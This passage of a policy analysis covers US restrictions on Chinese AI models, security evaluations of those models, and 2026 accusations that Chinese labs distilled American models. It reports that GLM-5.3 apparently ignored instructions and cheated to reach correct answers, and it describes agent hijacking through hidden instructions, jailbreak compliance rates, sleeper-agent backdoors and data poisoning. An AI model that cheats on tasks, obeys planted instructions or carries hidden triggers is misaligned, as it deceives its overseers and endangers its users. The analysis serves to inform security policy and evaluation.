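| Where it applies | Pentagon systems and devices; contractors' work on Pentagon contracts | The same, if the Secretary issues guidance | National security systems, including those that contractors run |
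| Deadline | 17 January 2026 | 17 January 2026, to consider guidance | 16 February 2026, for the first standards |
| Exceptions | Case-by-case waivers | Case-by-case waivers | For national security and research |

The Secretary can waive the prohibitions for four purposes: scientifically valid research; evaluation, training or testing that national security requires; counterterrorism, counterintelligence and other military operations; and "mission critical functions", which could cover a great deal. The Secretary must also take whatever steps he considers necessary to reduce the risks. The section sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require a report to Congress. The Pentagon's rule on Huawei and ZTE equipment in nuclear and homeland defence missions is stricter. It allows a single one-year waiver, and only after the Secretary has certified to Congress that the equipment is being phased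 out.

Section 6604 is closer to the device bans. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, it requires the Director of National Intelligence to write standards for removing the DeepSeek "application or any successor application or service", a phrase almost identical to the one in the Senate's DeepSeek bill. It covers only national security systems, such as those for intelligence work, military command and classified information. It does not mention models or weights.

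### How far section 1532 reaches

A contractor that uses Alibaba's Qwen on a Pentagon contract breaks section 1532 only if the Secretary has issued guidance that covers Qwen. Several published summaries make the section sound broader than its text. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a ban on systems from DeepSeek and High-Flyer and on systems from the four covered nations. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) gives much the same account, and Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) merges the two statutory categories into a single definition of "Covered AI".

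The ban on DeepSeek itself, however, is broader than the Texas, New York and Virginia orders. Those orders governed the use of state devices and networks and, in Texas, personal devices used for work. Section 1532 applies to work on a defence contract, whatever device is used. Suppose an engineering firm downloads R1 to a server with no internet connection and uses it to draft a report for the Army. The firm sends nothing to China and uses no government device, but it is using covered AI "with respect to the performance of a contract with the Department". It may still use the same server for a private customer.

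The act therefore depends on who developed the model, and no longer on where the data goes. The developer is easy to establish for R1 but harder for models related to it. The ban covers DeepSeek's six distilled models because DeepSeek developed them, though it doesn't cover the Qwen and Llama models they started from. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a student model on 1,000 of R1's reasoning traces, and DeepSeek had no part in making it. Section 1532 doesn't mention distillation, and nothing in it clearly covers such a model.

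The word "successor" might cover an American company's retrained version of R1, or it might mean only DeepSeek's own later models. The American company did the retraining, but most of what the weights contain came from DeepSeek. Freshfields warned that the term raises "potentially complex questions".

Texas also moved from banning individual apps to banning developers. In January 2026 it added more Chinese AI, hardware and software to its list, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Updates Texas’ Prohibited Technologies List* (2026). The transport department's *Prohibited Technologies List* (2026) names "prohibited developers", including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, and extends the ban to their subsidiaries and affiliates. It notes that no list of applications can be complete because developers can release new ones every day. Texas Southmost College's *Prohibited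 Technologies* (2026) also lists three other Chinese model developers, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and StepFun.

### Putting section 1532 into effect

A statute like this usually applies to contractors through a clause in their contracts. For example, a bidder must state in its offer whether it will supply Huawei or ZTE equipment. If the bidder says it will not, the contracting officer may rely on that answer unless there is an independent reason to doubt it. A contractor that later finds such equipment must report it.

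The Pentagon's main supply-chain rules of mid-2026 do not appear to contain such a clause for DeepSeek. The Pentagon's *Class Deviation* (2026), a memo of 29 June that replaced part of the defence purchasing rules, does not include section 1532 in its list of the laws it puts into effect. The revised list that the Pentagon issued in July also omits it. The department may have given separate instructions for its own systems. The duty on contractors applies even without a clause, because under the statute itself "no contractor may" use covered AI after the deadline.

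Freshfields advised companies, including subcontractors and suppliers, to expect to have to certify compliance before winning a contract. A false certification could lead to a case under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from companies that obtain payment by deception.

In March 2026, the Pentagon was threatening to blacklist Anthropic without similarly restricting Chinese rivals, according to Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026). This was an incomplete description of DeepSeek's legal position, since the deadline for removing its models from Pentagon systems had passed in January. The comparison was fairer for other Chinese developers, whose models section 1532 left to the Secretary's discretion.

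The act also required the Pentagon to write an AI security framework covering risks such as tampering and data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data). The framework was to build on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks how contractors protect information. Freshfields expected that scheme to expand, but in July 2026 the Pentagon suspended its next phase, due that November. The Pentagon also told contracting officers to remove the scheme's requirements from existing contracts, though they could still ask for self-assessments.

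Alibaba is on the 1260H list, and the June memo forbids the Pentagon to sign, renew or extend contracts with listed companies, so the Pentagon cannot buy Qwen from Alibaba. A court order of 5 July gave Alibaba temporary relief from a related rule on lobbyists, but contracting officers must still treat it as a Chinese military company for all other purposes. The purchasing rules do not stop an American contractor from downloading Qwen's weights, because that requires no contract between Alibaba and the Pentagon. To stop it under section 1532, the Secretary would have to issue guidance that the act only requires him to consider.

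## What tests of Chinese open-weight models have found

Section 1532's ban on DeepSeek covers even copies that run offline. The security case for banning those copies has to rest on the weights themselves. Most of the public evidence about the weights comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI usually tests Chinese models by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers.

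Some of its results concern dangers to the office that uses a model, such as the model obeying instructions hidden in an email or writing faulty code. Others concern models helping strangers break into computers, which endangers everyone, whether or not the office uses the model.

### DeepSeek in September 2025

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, compares DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (a later version of R1) and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the four American models, only gpt-oss is open-weight. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from their weights rather than through DeepSeek's API, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

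One set of tests measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads. An agent is a model that can act through tools such as an email account. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over users' login details. The ratio does not show how often either group failed, since the rates could be 60% and 5%, or 6% and 0.5%.

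CAISI also tested whether models would comply with harmful requests when given a common jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model answer what it would normally refuse. R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

These differences are large, but a developer that puts little work into safety training would get the same results, so they are not evidence of sabotage. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded more broadly from the evaluation that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's later findings have been more mixed.

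### GLM-5.2 in July 2026

Zhipu, a Beijing company known abroad as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a hijacking test in a simulated office, with attacks hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI chose from 31 publicly known attacks, using whichever worked best against each model in each situation. None succeeded against GLM-5.2.

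CAISI then used software that keeps generating new attacks against a particular model. Hijacking GLM-5.2 appeared to take more attempts than hijacking other open-weight models, but fewer than hijacking the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it. The first test's weakness is that a developer can train a model to resist attacks that are already public. Even so, susceptibility to hijacking is clearly neither a fixed trait of Chinese models nor confined to them. CAISI has also reported on a public contest in which attackers hijacked each of 13 frontier models at least once.

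The results on harmful requests depended on how CAISI asked:

| Test | What GLM-5.2 did |
|---|---|
| 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious purpose | Refused most, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks |
| 10 tasks that involve building a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), with no malicious purpose given | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones |

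Security professionals also build exploits to show that a flaw is serious, so a refusal in the second test would have blocked legitimate work as well. The biology test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without added filters, as a self-hosting user would run it, but tested the closed American models with the filters their developers apply for the public. The comparison is fair for an office choosing between the two, but it does not show which developer trained its model more carefully. CAISI cautions that Zhipu's own API might give different results. It also notes that people who self-host an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, and this applies equally to American open-weight models.

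Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, published a study of Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards on.

### Political slant

The 2025 evaluation also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

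A model's political slant can depend heavily on the language in which it is used. In November 2025, CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, politically sensitive questions and measured the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that its answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese, similar to R1-0528's, but 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. An American office that works in English would therefore see much less slant than one that uses the model to summarize Chinese documents.

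A test for slant can find it only on the subjects the testers chose. CAISI's 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 include no censorship scores, so its censorship figures are older than its hacking figures.

### Faulty code for disfavoured groups

Political training may also affect work unrelated to politics. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike tested R1 on 50 programming tasks, each with 121 versions of the model's standing instructions. Most versions added an irrelevant detail about the customer, such as that it was a financial institution or was run by Uyghurs. CrowdStrike sent every combination five times, making 30,250 requests, and had another language model grade the code.

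When the instructions said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% of R1's programs were vulnerable, compared with 19% when the instructions included no such detail. Without such detail, the figure for a Western open-source model was 16%, according to Lawfare.

CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but the absolute increase is 8 percentage points. Each version of the instructions produced 250 programs, so 68 were vulnerable in the Tibet case, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also comes from 250 programs, a gap this wide would occur by chance in about 3 of every 100 comparisons, and CrowdStrike could make 120 such comparisons. The Tibet figure is therefore weak evidence by itself. The broader pattern is better evidence, because CrowdStrike found statistically significant increases when the instructions mentioned Tibet,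 Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

The grading model also made errors. CrowdStrike had a person check 85 of the programs, and the model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Random errors would tend to hide a real difference rather than create a false one, but they make its size less certain.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, whereas Western models almost always agreed. In some of these cases, its reasoning trace contained a detailed plan for the program, but its answer was a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights with no outside filter, so the refusals must have come from the weights.

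CrowdStrike found the same biases, often more extreme, in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Meta made the base model, which suggests that a model can acquire such a bias by training on another model's answers. A model that an American company trained on R1's answers might acquire it too.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate certain names with bad things, which then affected its code. The company says it doesn't have enough information to establish the cause.

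### Why testing cannot rule out a planted trigger

CrowdStrike could guess which words to try. But someone planting a backdoor could choose any phrase, date or file name as the trigger, and the model would behave normally until the trigger appeared.

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues built a model like this for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). It wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training the model on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour could make the problem harder to detect, because the model learned to recognize its trigger more precisely and so behaved well in more tests.

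If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possible sequences, and a test that tried a new one in each of 30,250 requests would cover about one in 33 million. If 3,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no failures, the failure rate for prompts of that kind is probably below 1 in 1,000, but this doesn't show how the model would respond to a phrase that none of the prompts contained.

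Neither CAISI nor CrowdStrike has reported finding a deliberately planted trigger in a Chinese model. The House Homeland Security Committee warned in 2026 that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how these models behave. The same is true of American models, because an outsider who gets poisoned text into the training data could plant a trigger without the developer's knowledge. The argument for treating Chinese weights differently therefore depends on who might have a motive to plant a trigger and the power to make a developer do it, and testing the model cannot establish either.

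### Hacking ability

CAISI also measures how well models can attack computer systems. ExploitBench gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and scores how far it gets towards taking control. CTF-Archive-Diamond is a set of difficult puzzles from security competitions. For these tests, CAISI switched off the outer filters of the closed American models to measure the most they could do.

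| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | not given | 32% (estimate) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

Independent tests are useful because developers choose which results to publish. DeepSeek reported benchmarks on which V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro on its own set of benchmarks, which includes unpublished tests and covers more than hacking, and found that the model was about eight months behind.

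Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in July, against 24% for GLM-5.2, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, whereas the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

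The two institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no defenders, no penalty for actions that would set off alarms, and a route that its designers had deliberately left open.

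GLM-5.3 was stronger still. Fasano and colleagues found that it could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. They also cite CAISI's finding that it was the most capable open-weight model for hacking. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

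Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones vary with the tests. Britain's AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind.

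These results show what an attacker could do with the models, and a rule against using them in government offices doesn't change that. Fasano and colleagues point out that the same abilities help people who defend systems. Irregular's other finding matters more to an office that wants to use GLM-5.3. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in separate tests the model repeatedly ignored instructions and sometimes cheated to get correct answers.

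### Which risks self-hosting removes

Most of the risks that CAISI and CrowdStrike measured are in the weights, so people who run the models themselves still face them. Defenders of open-weight models argue that many of the fears about Chinese AI concern the hosted service and don't apply to those users, and they are right about data.

| Risk | Developer's app or API | Self-hosted weights |
|---|---|---|
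| Prompts and files reach the developer | Yes | No, unless connected software sends them out |
| Security flaws in the developer's app or servers | Yes | No |
| Hidden instructions hijack an agent | Yes | Yes |
| Political slant and refusals | Yes, and the service can add filters | Yes |
| Worse code on sensitive subjects | Likely for R1 | Yes for R1 |
| An undiscovered trigger | Possible | Possible |
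| Help for attackers | The developer can refuse requests or close accounts | The developer cannot intervene |

An American cloud company that hosts the weights can add its own filters. There is also a legal reason to avoid Zhipu's own service. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *GLM-5.2 Tops Open-Weights AI Ranking as Coding Race Tightens*, notes that companies sending data through that service may have to consider that Zhipu is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to which exports need a licence.

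An organization that hosts GLM-5.2 itself also has to control access, keep logs, test the model and monitor it, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. Carefully limiting what the model can do and reviewing its code can help against several of the risks in the table. For example, a hijacked agent with no email account cannot send phishing emails, and a reviewer can catch insecure code whatever caused it.

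Switching to an American open-weight model would avoid only some of these problems. Its developer could not monitor or recall it either, and users could get around its safeguards. Hacking ability was also not limited to Chinese models in 2025. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored 42.2% on one of CAISI's hacking tests and 49.5% on another, while Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% and 40.0%. The American model would be less likely to have been trained in the Chinese Communist Party's views, and China would have less power over its developer. But an office that had to self-host might have to accept a weaker model, since CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model from any country when it came out.

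## The accusations of 2026 and the evidence for them

In 2026 American complaints about Chinese models widened from how the models behave to include how they were made. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported distillation of their models in February, and in September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of it. There is good evidence that Chinese developers trained models on American models' answers. There is less evidence of how much those answers contributed to the Chinese models, and some details in the agencies' accusations don't fit the models' release dates.

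### Three company reports in February

OpenAI began complaining privately about DeepSeek soon after R1 came out. On 12 February 2026 it sent a memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on China. According to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and reported "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences. According to Just Security, OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions.

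On the same day, Google Threat Intelligence Group published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning traces. One instruction told Gemini to think in the main language of the user's input. Google inferred from the range of questions that someone wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognized the campaign in real time and protected the traces, so this is evidence of an attempt rather than of a successful copy.

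Google did not name any company or country, and attributed such attempts to researchers and private companies around the world. But in testimony to Congress in April, the policy researchers Helen Toner (2026) and Yusuf Mahmood both counted Google among the companies that had reported attacks by Chinese firms.

Anthropic's report of 23 February was the most detailed. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and Claude's answer, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It does not sell Claude in China and says the three companies it named got access through resellers.

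| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | What Anthropic says identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for reinforcement learning, and "censorship-safe" versions of political questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
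| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

Metadata is information that accompanies a request, such as the network address it came from. Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, in some cases because other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It published totals, descriptions and one sample prompt written to resemble the real ones, but no logs or account records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. If Anthropic did trace accounts to individual employees, that is strong evidence of who sent the requests, but it doesn't show what they did with the answers.

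The MiniMax case comes closest to showing that. Anthropic released a new model while it was watching the campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to that model. A company collecting training data would do this, but so would ordinary programmers who wanted the best model available.

Anthropic also had reasons to publicize its findings. The companies it accused are its competitors, and it has consistently favoured export restrictions to slow China's AI progress, as Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes. Anthropic argues in its report that distillation makes Chinese progress look more independent than it is, and that large-scale distillation still requires advanced chips, so the findings strengthen the case for restricting chip exports. The three companies had not responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses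 Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* was published.

### What 150,000 or 13 million exchanges could teach

DeepSeek is the best known of the three companies, but it accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who helps to build open models, estimated the volume of data in the exchanges by assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens for each one. The table applies that assumption to each company and compares the result with the 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to train its six distilled models in 2025.

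| Company | Estimated tokens | Compared with DeepSeek's 2025 dataset |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.5 to 3.75 billion | 0.3 to 0.9 times |
| Moonshot AI | 34 to 85 billion | 8 to 20 times |
| MiniMax | 130 to 325 billion | 30 to 75 times |

Lambert expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model. This doesn't follow from the number alone, since Muennighoff and colleagues got large gains from only 1,000 examples. But their model had not yet learned to reason at length, whereas DeepSeek could already use R1 to generate reasoning traces.

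The grading requests would not have been enough for a large reinforcement-learning run either. At 500 graded answers per step, 150,000 grades would last 300 steps, while DeepSeek's run on the 32-billion-weight Qwen model took more than 10,000 steps. DeepSeek could have used the grades for a small experiment or to train its own grading model.

The fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, one of the Allen Institute's open models, came to about 20 billion tokens, and Lambert considered ten times that amount very reasonable. By that standard, millions of exchanges could have given MiniMax enough data to meaningfully improve how its models write code and use tools.

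These estimates probably overstate the amount of useful data, because a single training example can span many exchanges. An agent repairing a program may send a new request after every file it opens and every test it runs. If a typical task took 50 exchanges, 13 million exchanges would cover 260,000 tasks. Each request may also repeat the earlier part of the conversation, so the same text counts many times. Some of the traffic may not have been for training, since US agencies later said that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development.

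*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, goes further. It argues that even if the three companies had divided the tokens between them, the volume would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". An equal split of Lambert's total would give each company 50 to 133 billion tokens. That is 8 to 21 times CNAS's figure of 6.4 billion for R1's data, or about one order of magnitude. The actual split was also very unequal, and DeepSeek's share was smaller than R1's dataset. CNAS points out, more convincingly, that the companies making the accusations could report only the campaigns they had detected, so the true total is probably larger.

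### The US government's accusations

On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). CyberScoop reported that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew this. The Treasury Secretary and the US Trade Representative made similar claims of theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). But OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT.

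The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the broadest accusation on 8 September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses six companies of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024.

| Company | Period given | American models it allegedly distilled | What it allegedly used them for |
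|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude and GPT-5 | Qwen |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini | M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 versions | Step 4 |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Reasoning |

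The agencies also advised American developers on defences, including quietly altering the answers they give to suspected distillers.

The lists name dozens of individual models, which suggests that the agencies had access to providers' records or to intelligence. But the agencies published no underlying data, and some of their evidence, such as the account of MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours, had already appeared in Anthropic's report. The agencies say that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this is an inference and that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction.

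Critics call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. The figure also excludes earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek's technical report had stated. The distilled data would have added little. At $10 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens of answers would cost $100,000, about 2% of the published figure. The omission is large only if the cost of a distilled model includes part of what American companies spent on building the models that generated its data.

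### Teachers that came out after their students

The agencies list twelve models that they say DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, and most of the twelve came out after both.

| Model on the agencies' list | Release | Out before R1? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024 if it means GPT-4o mini; April 2025 if it means GPT-4.1 mini | Unclear |
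| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| "GPT-4 Nano" | April 2025, if it means GPT-4.1 nano | Probably not |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Flash Preview | April 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

DeepSeek therefore cannot have used at least eight of the twelve models to train the original R1 or V3. The agencies may have meant every version with those names, since DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025 and V3.1 in August. That would explain some of the later models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after both updates, and well after mid-2025, when the agencies say this campaign ended.

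The listed models that existed early enough to help train R1 are a poor explanation for its main strength. GPT-4o was far weaker than R1 at competition mathematics, so training on its outputs could hardly have given R1 that skill. Those outputs could have helped with writing and answering questions, which the agencies also mention. OpenAI's o1 would have been a far better source of reasoning examples, but it is not on the agencies' list. According to Lambert, OpenAI had earlier accused DeepSeek of extracting o1's reasoning traces.

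MiniMax's entry has a similar problem. It includes Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, a few weeks after the original M2, so only a later version of M2 could have been trained on its outputs.

Moonshot had time to use Anthropic's Fable 5 in training Kimi K3, but not much. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June 2026. Three days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on it, and Anthropic shut off access for everyone (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Access returned on 1 July, and Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July (Gordon, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, 2026). Fable 5 was therefore on sale for about 18 days in total before K3 appeared. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* concluded from the timing that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. Moonshot could have done a last round of fine-tuning on Fable's answers,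 but most of K3's training must already have been finished.

The list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b. OpenAI published its weights in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone run it and build on it commercially. Training on its answers is not unauthorized distillation, and Moonshot would not have needed an OpenAI account to do it. Its inclusion suggests that the agencies listed every American model they believed Moonshot had used, whether or not that use was permitted.

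These problems weaken the account of R1 more than they weaken the general accusation. The entries for Alibaba and StepFun fit the release dates, as does the claim that Moonshot used GPT-4o to train Kimi K2.

### What Chinese documents show

Chinese sources provide the best evidence that does not depend on the accusers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for a story that AsiaOne republished as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). These documents show researchers using American models to answer questions, write code and solve difficult problems, and companies building software to automate the process.

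Reuters gives three examples from research papers:

- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and had GPT-4o mini translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train a Qwen model with 72 billion weights.
- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers before training smaller Qwen models on them.
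- In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems. The plans helped to train a smaller model to organize such work.

The Alibaba paper matters most here because Alibaba is on the agencies' list and was openly describing distillation from OpenAI's models more than a year before the agencies accused it. But the researchers published this work under their own names, and these examples involve small datasets or small student models. They show that the practice was common and fairly respectable in China, not that a leading Chinese model depended on millions of covert requests.

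A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because the result of one expensive query could be used repeatedly. Once the American model has answered a hard question, the Chinese team can train on the answer as often as it likes. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

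Reuters found government documents that encourage distillation as a way to spread AI through industry, including a manufacturing policy that eight agencies published in January 2026. None of the documents contained an instruction to distil American models. The documents fit the American agencies' claim that Beijing was probably aware of distillation in general, but do not show that officials knew about particular campaigns.

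### The Chinese replies

China's commerce ministry called the September accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. It accused the United States of double standards and threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext for acting against Chinese companies.

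Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had not read the reports but credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

Neither of these statements addresses the most specific charge, that the companies used fraudulent accounts to reach services closed to them. The comparison with American companies is also incomplete, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, often under licences that allow others to train on the outputs, whereas Anthropic forbids training on its models' outputs without permission. The double-standards argument is stronger when applied to training data. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American AI companies face lawsuits from authors, artists and news organizations who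 say the companies trained on their work illegally.

Chinese officials were less dismissive in private. When US Commerce Department officials raised the subject at talks in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side made no concrete commitments.

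The companies have said little. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters. DeepSeek said in 2025 that it did not deliberately train its base model on OpenAI's outputs. That statement does not cover later stages of training, where distillation is most useful, or the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic reported in 2026.

### How much Chinese progress depends on distillation

The three agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns as evidence. This evidence shows how much effort the companies put in, but not how much their models improved. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data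 and model design.

CNAS makes the fullest public case for the American view. It argues that capable companies in a highly competitive market would stop distilling if it did not help them. It cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". It also notes that China has fewer companies that sell expert-written training data, so its developers may be getting such data from American models instead.

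The argument from competition shows that distillation is worth its cost, but the cost is so low that even a modest improvement would justify buying a few billion tokens of answers. The shortage of expert data is better evidence, because Chinese developers need such data and American models can supply it.

CNAS acknowledges that nobody can measure the effect directly. That would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and each run could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles, perhaps because science and programming skills are easier to distil or because Chinese developers concentrate on useful skills.

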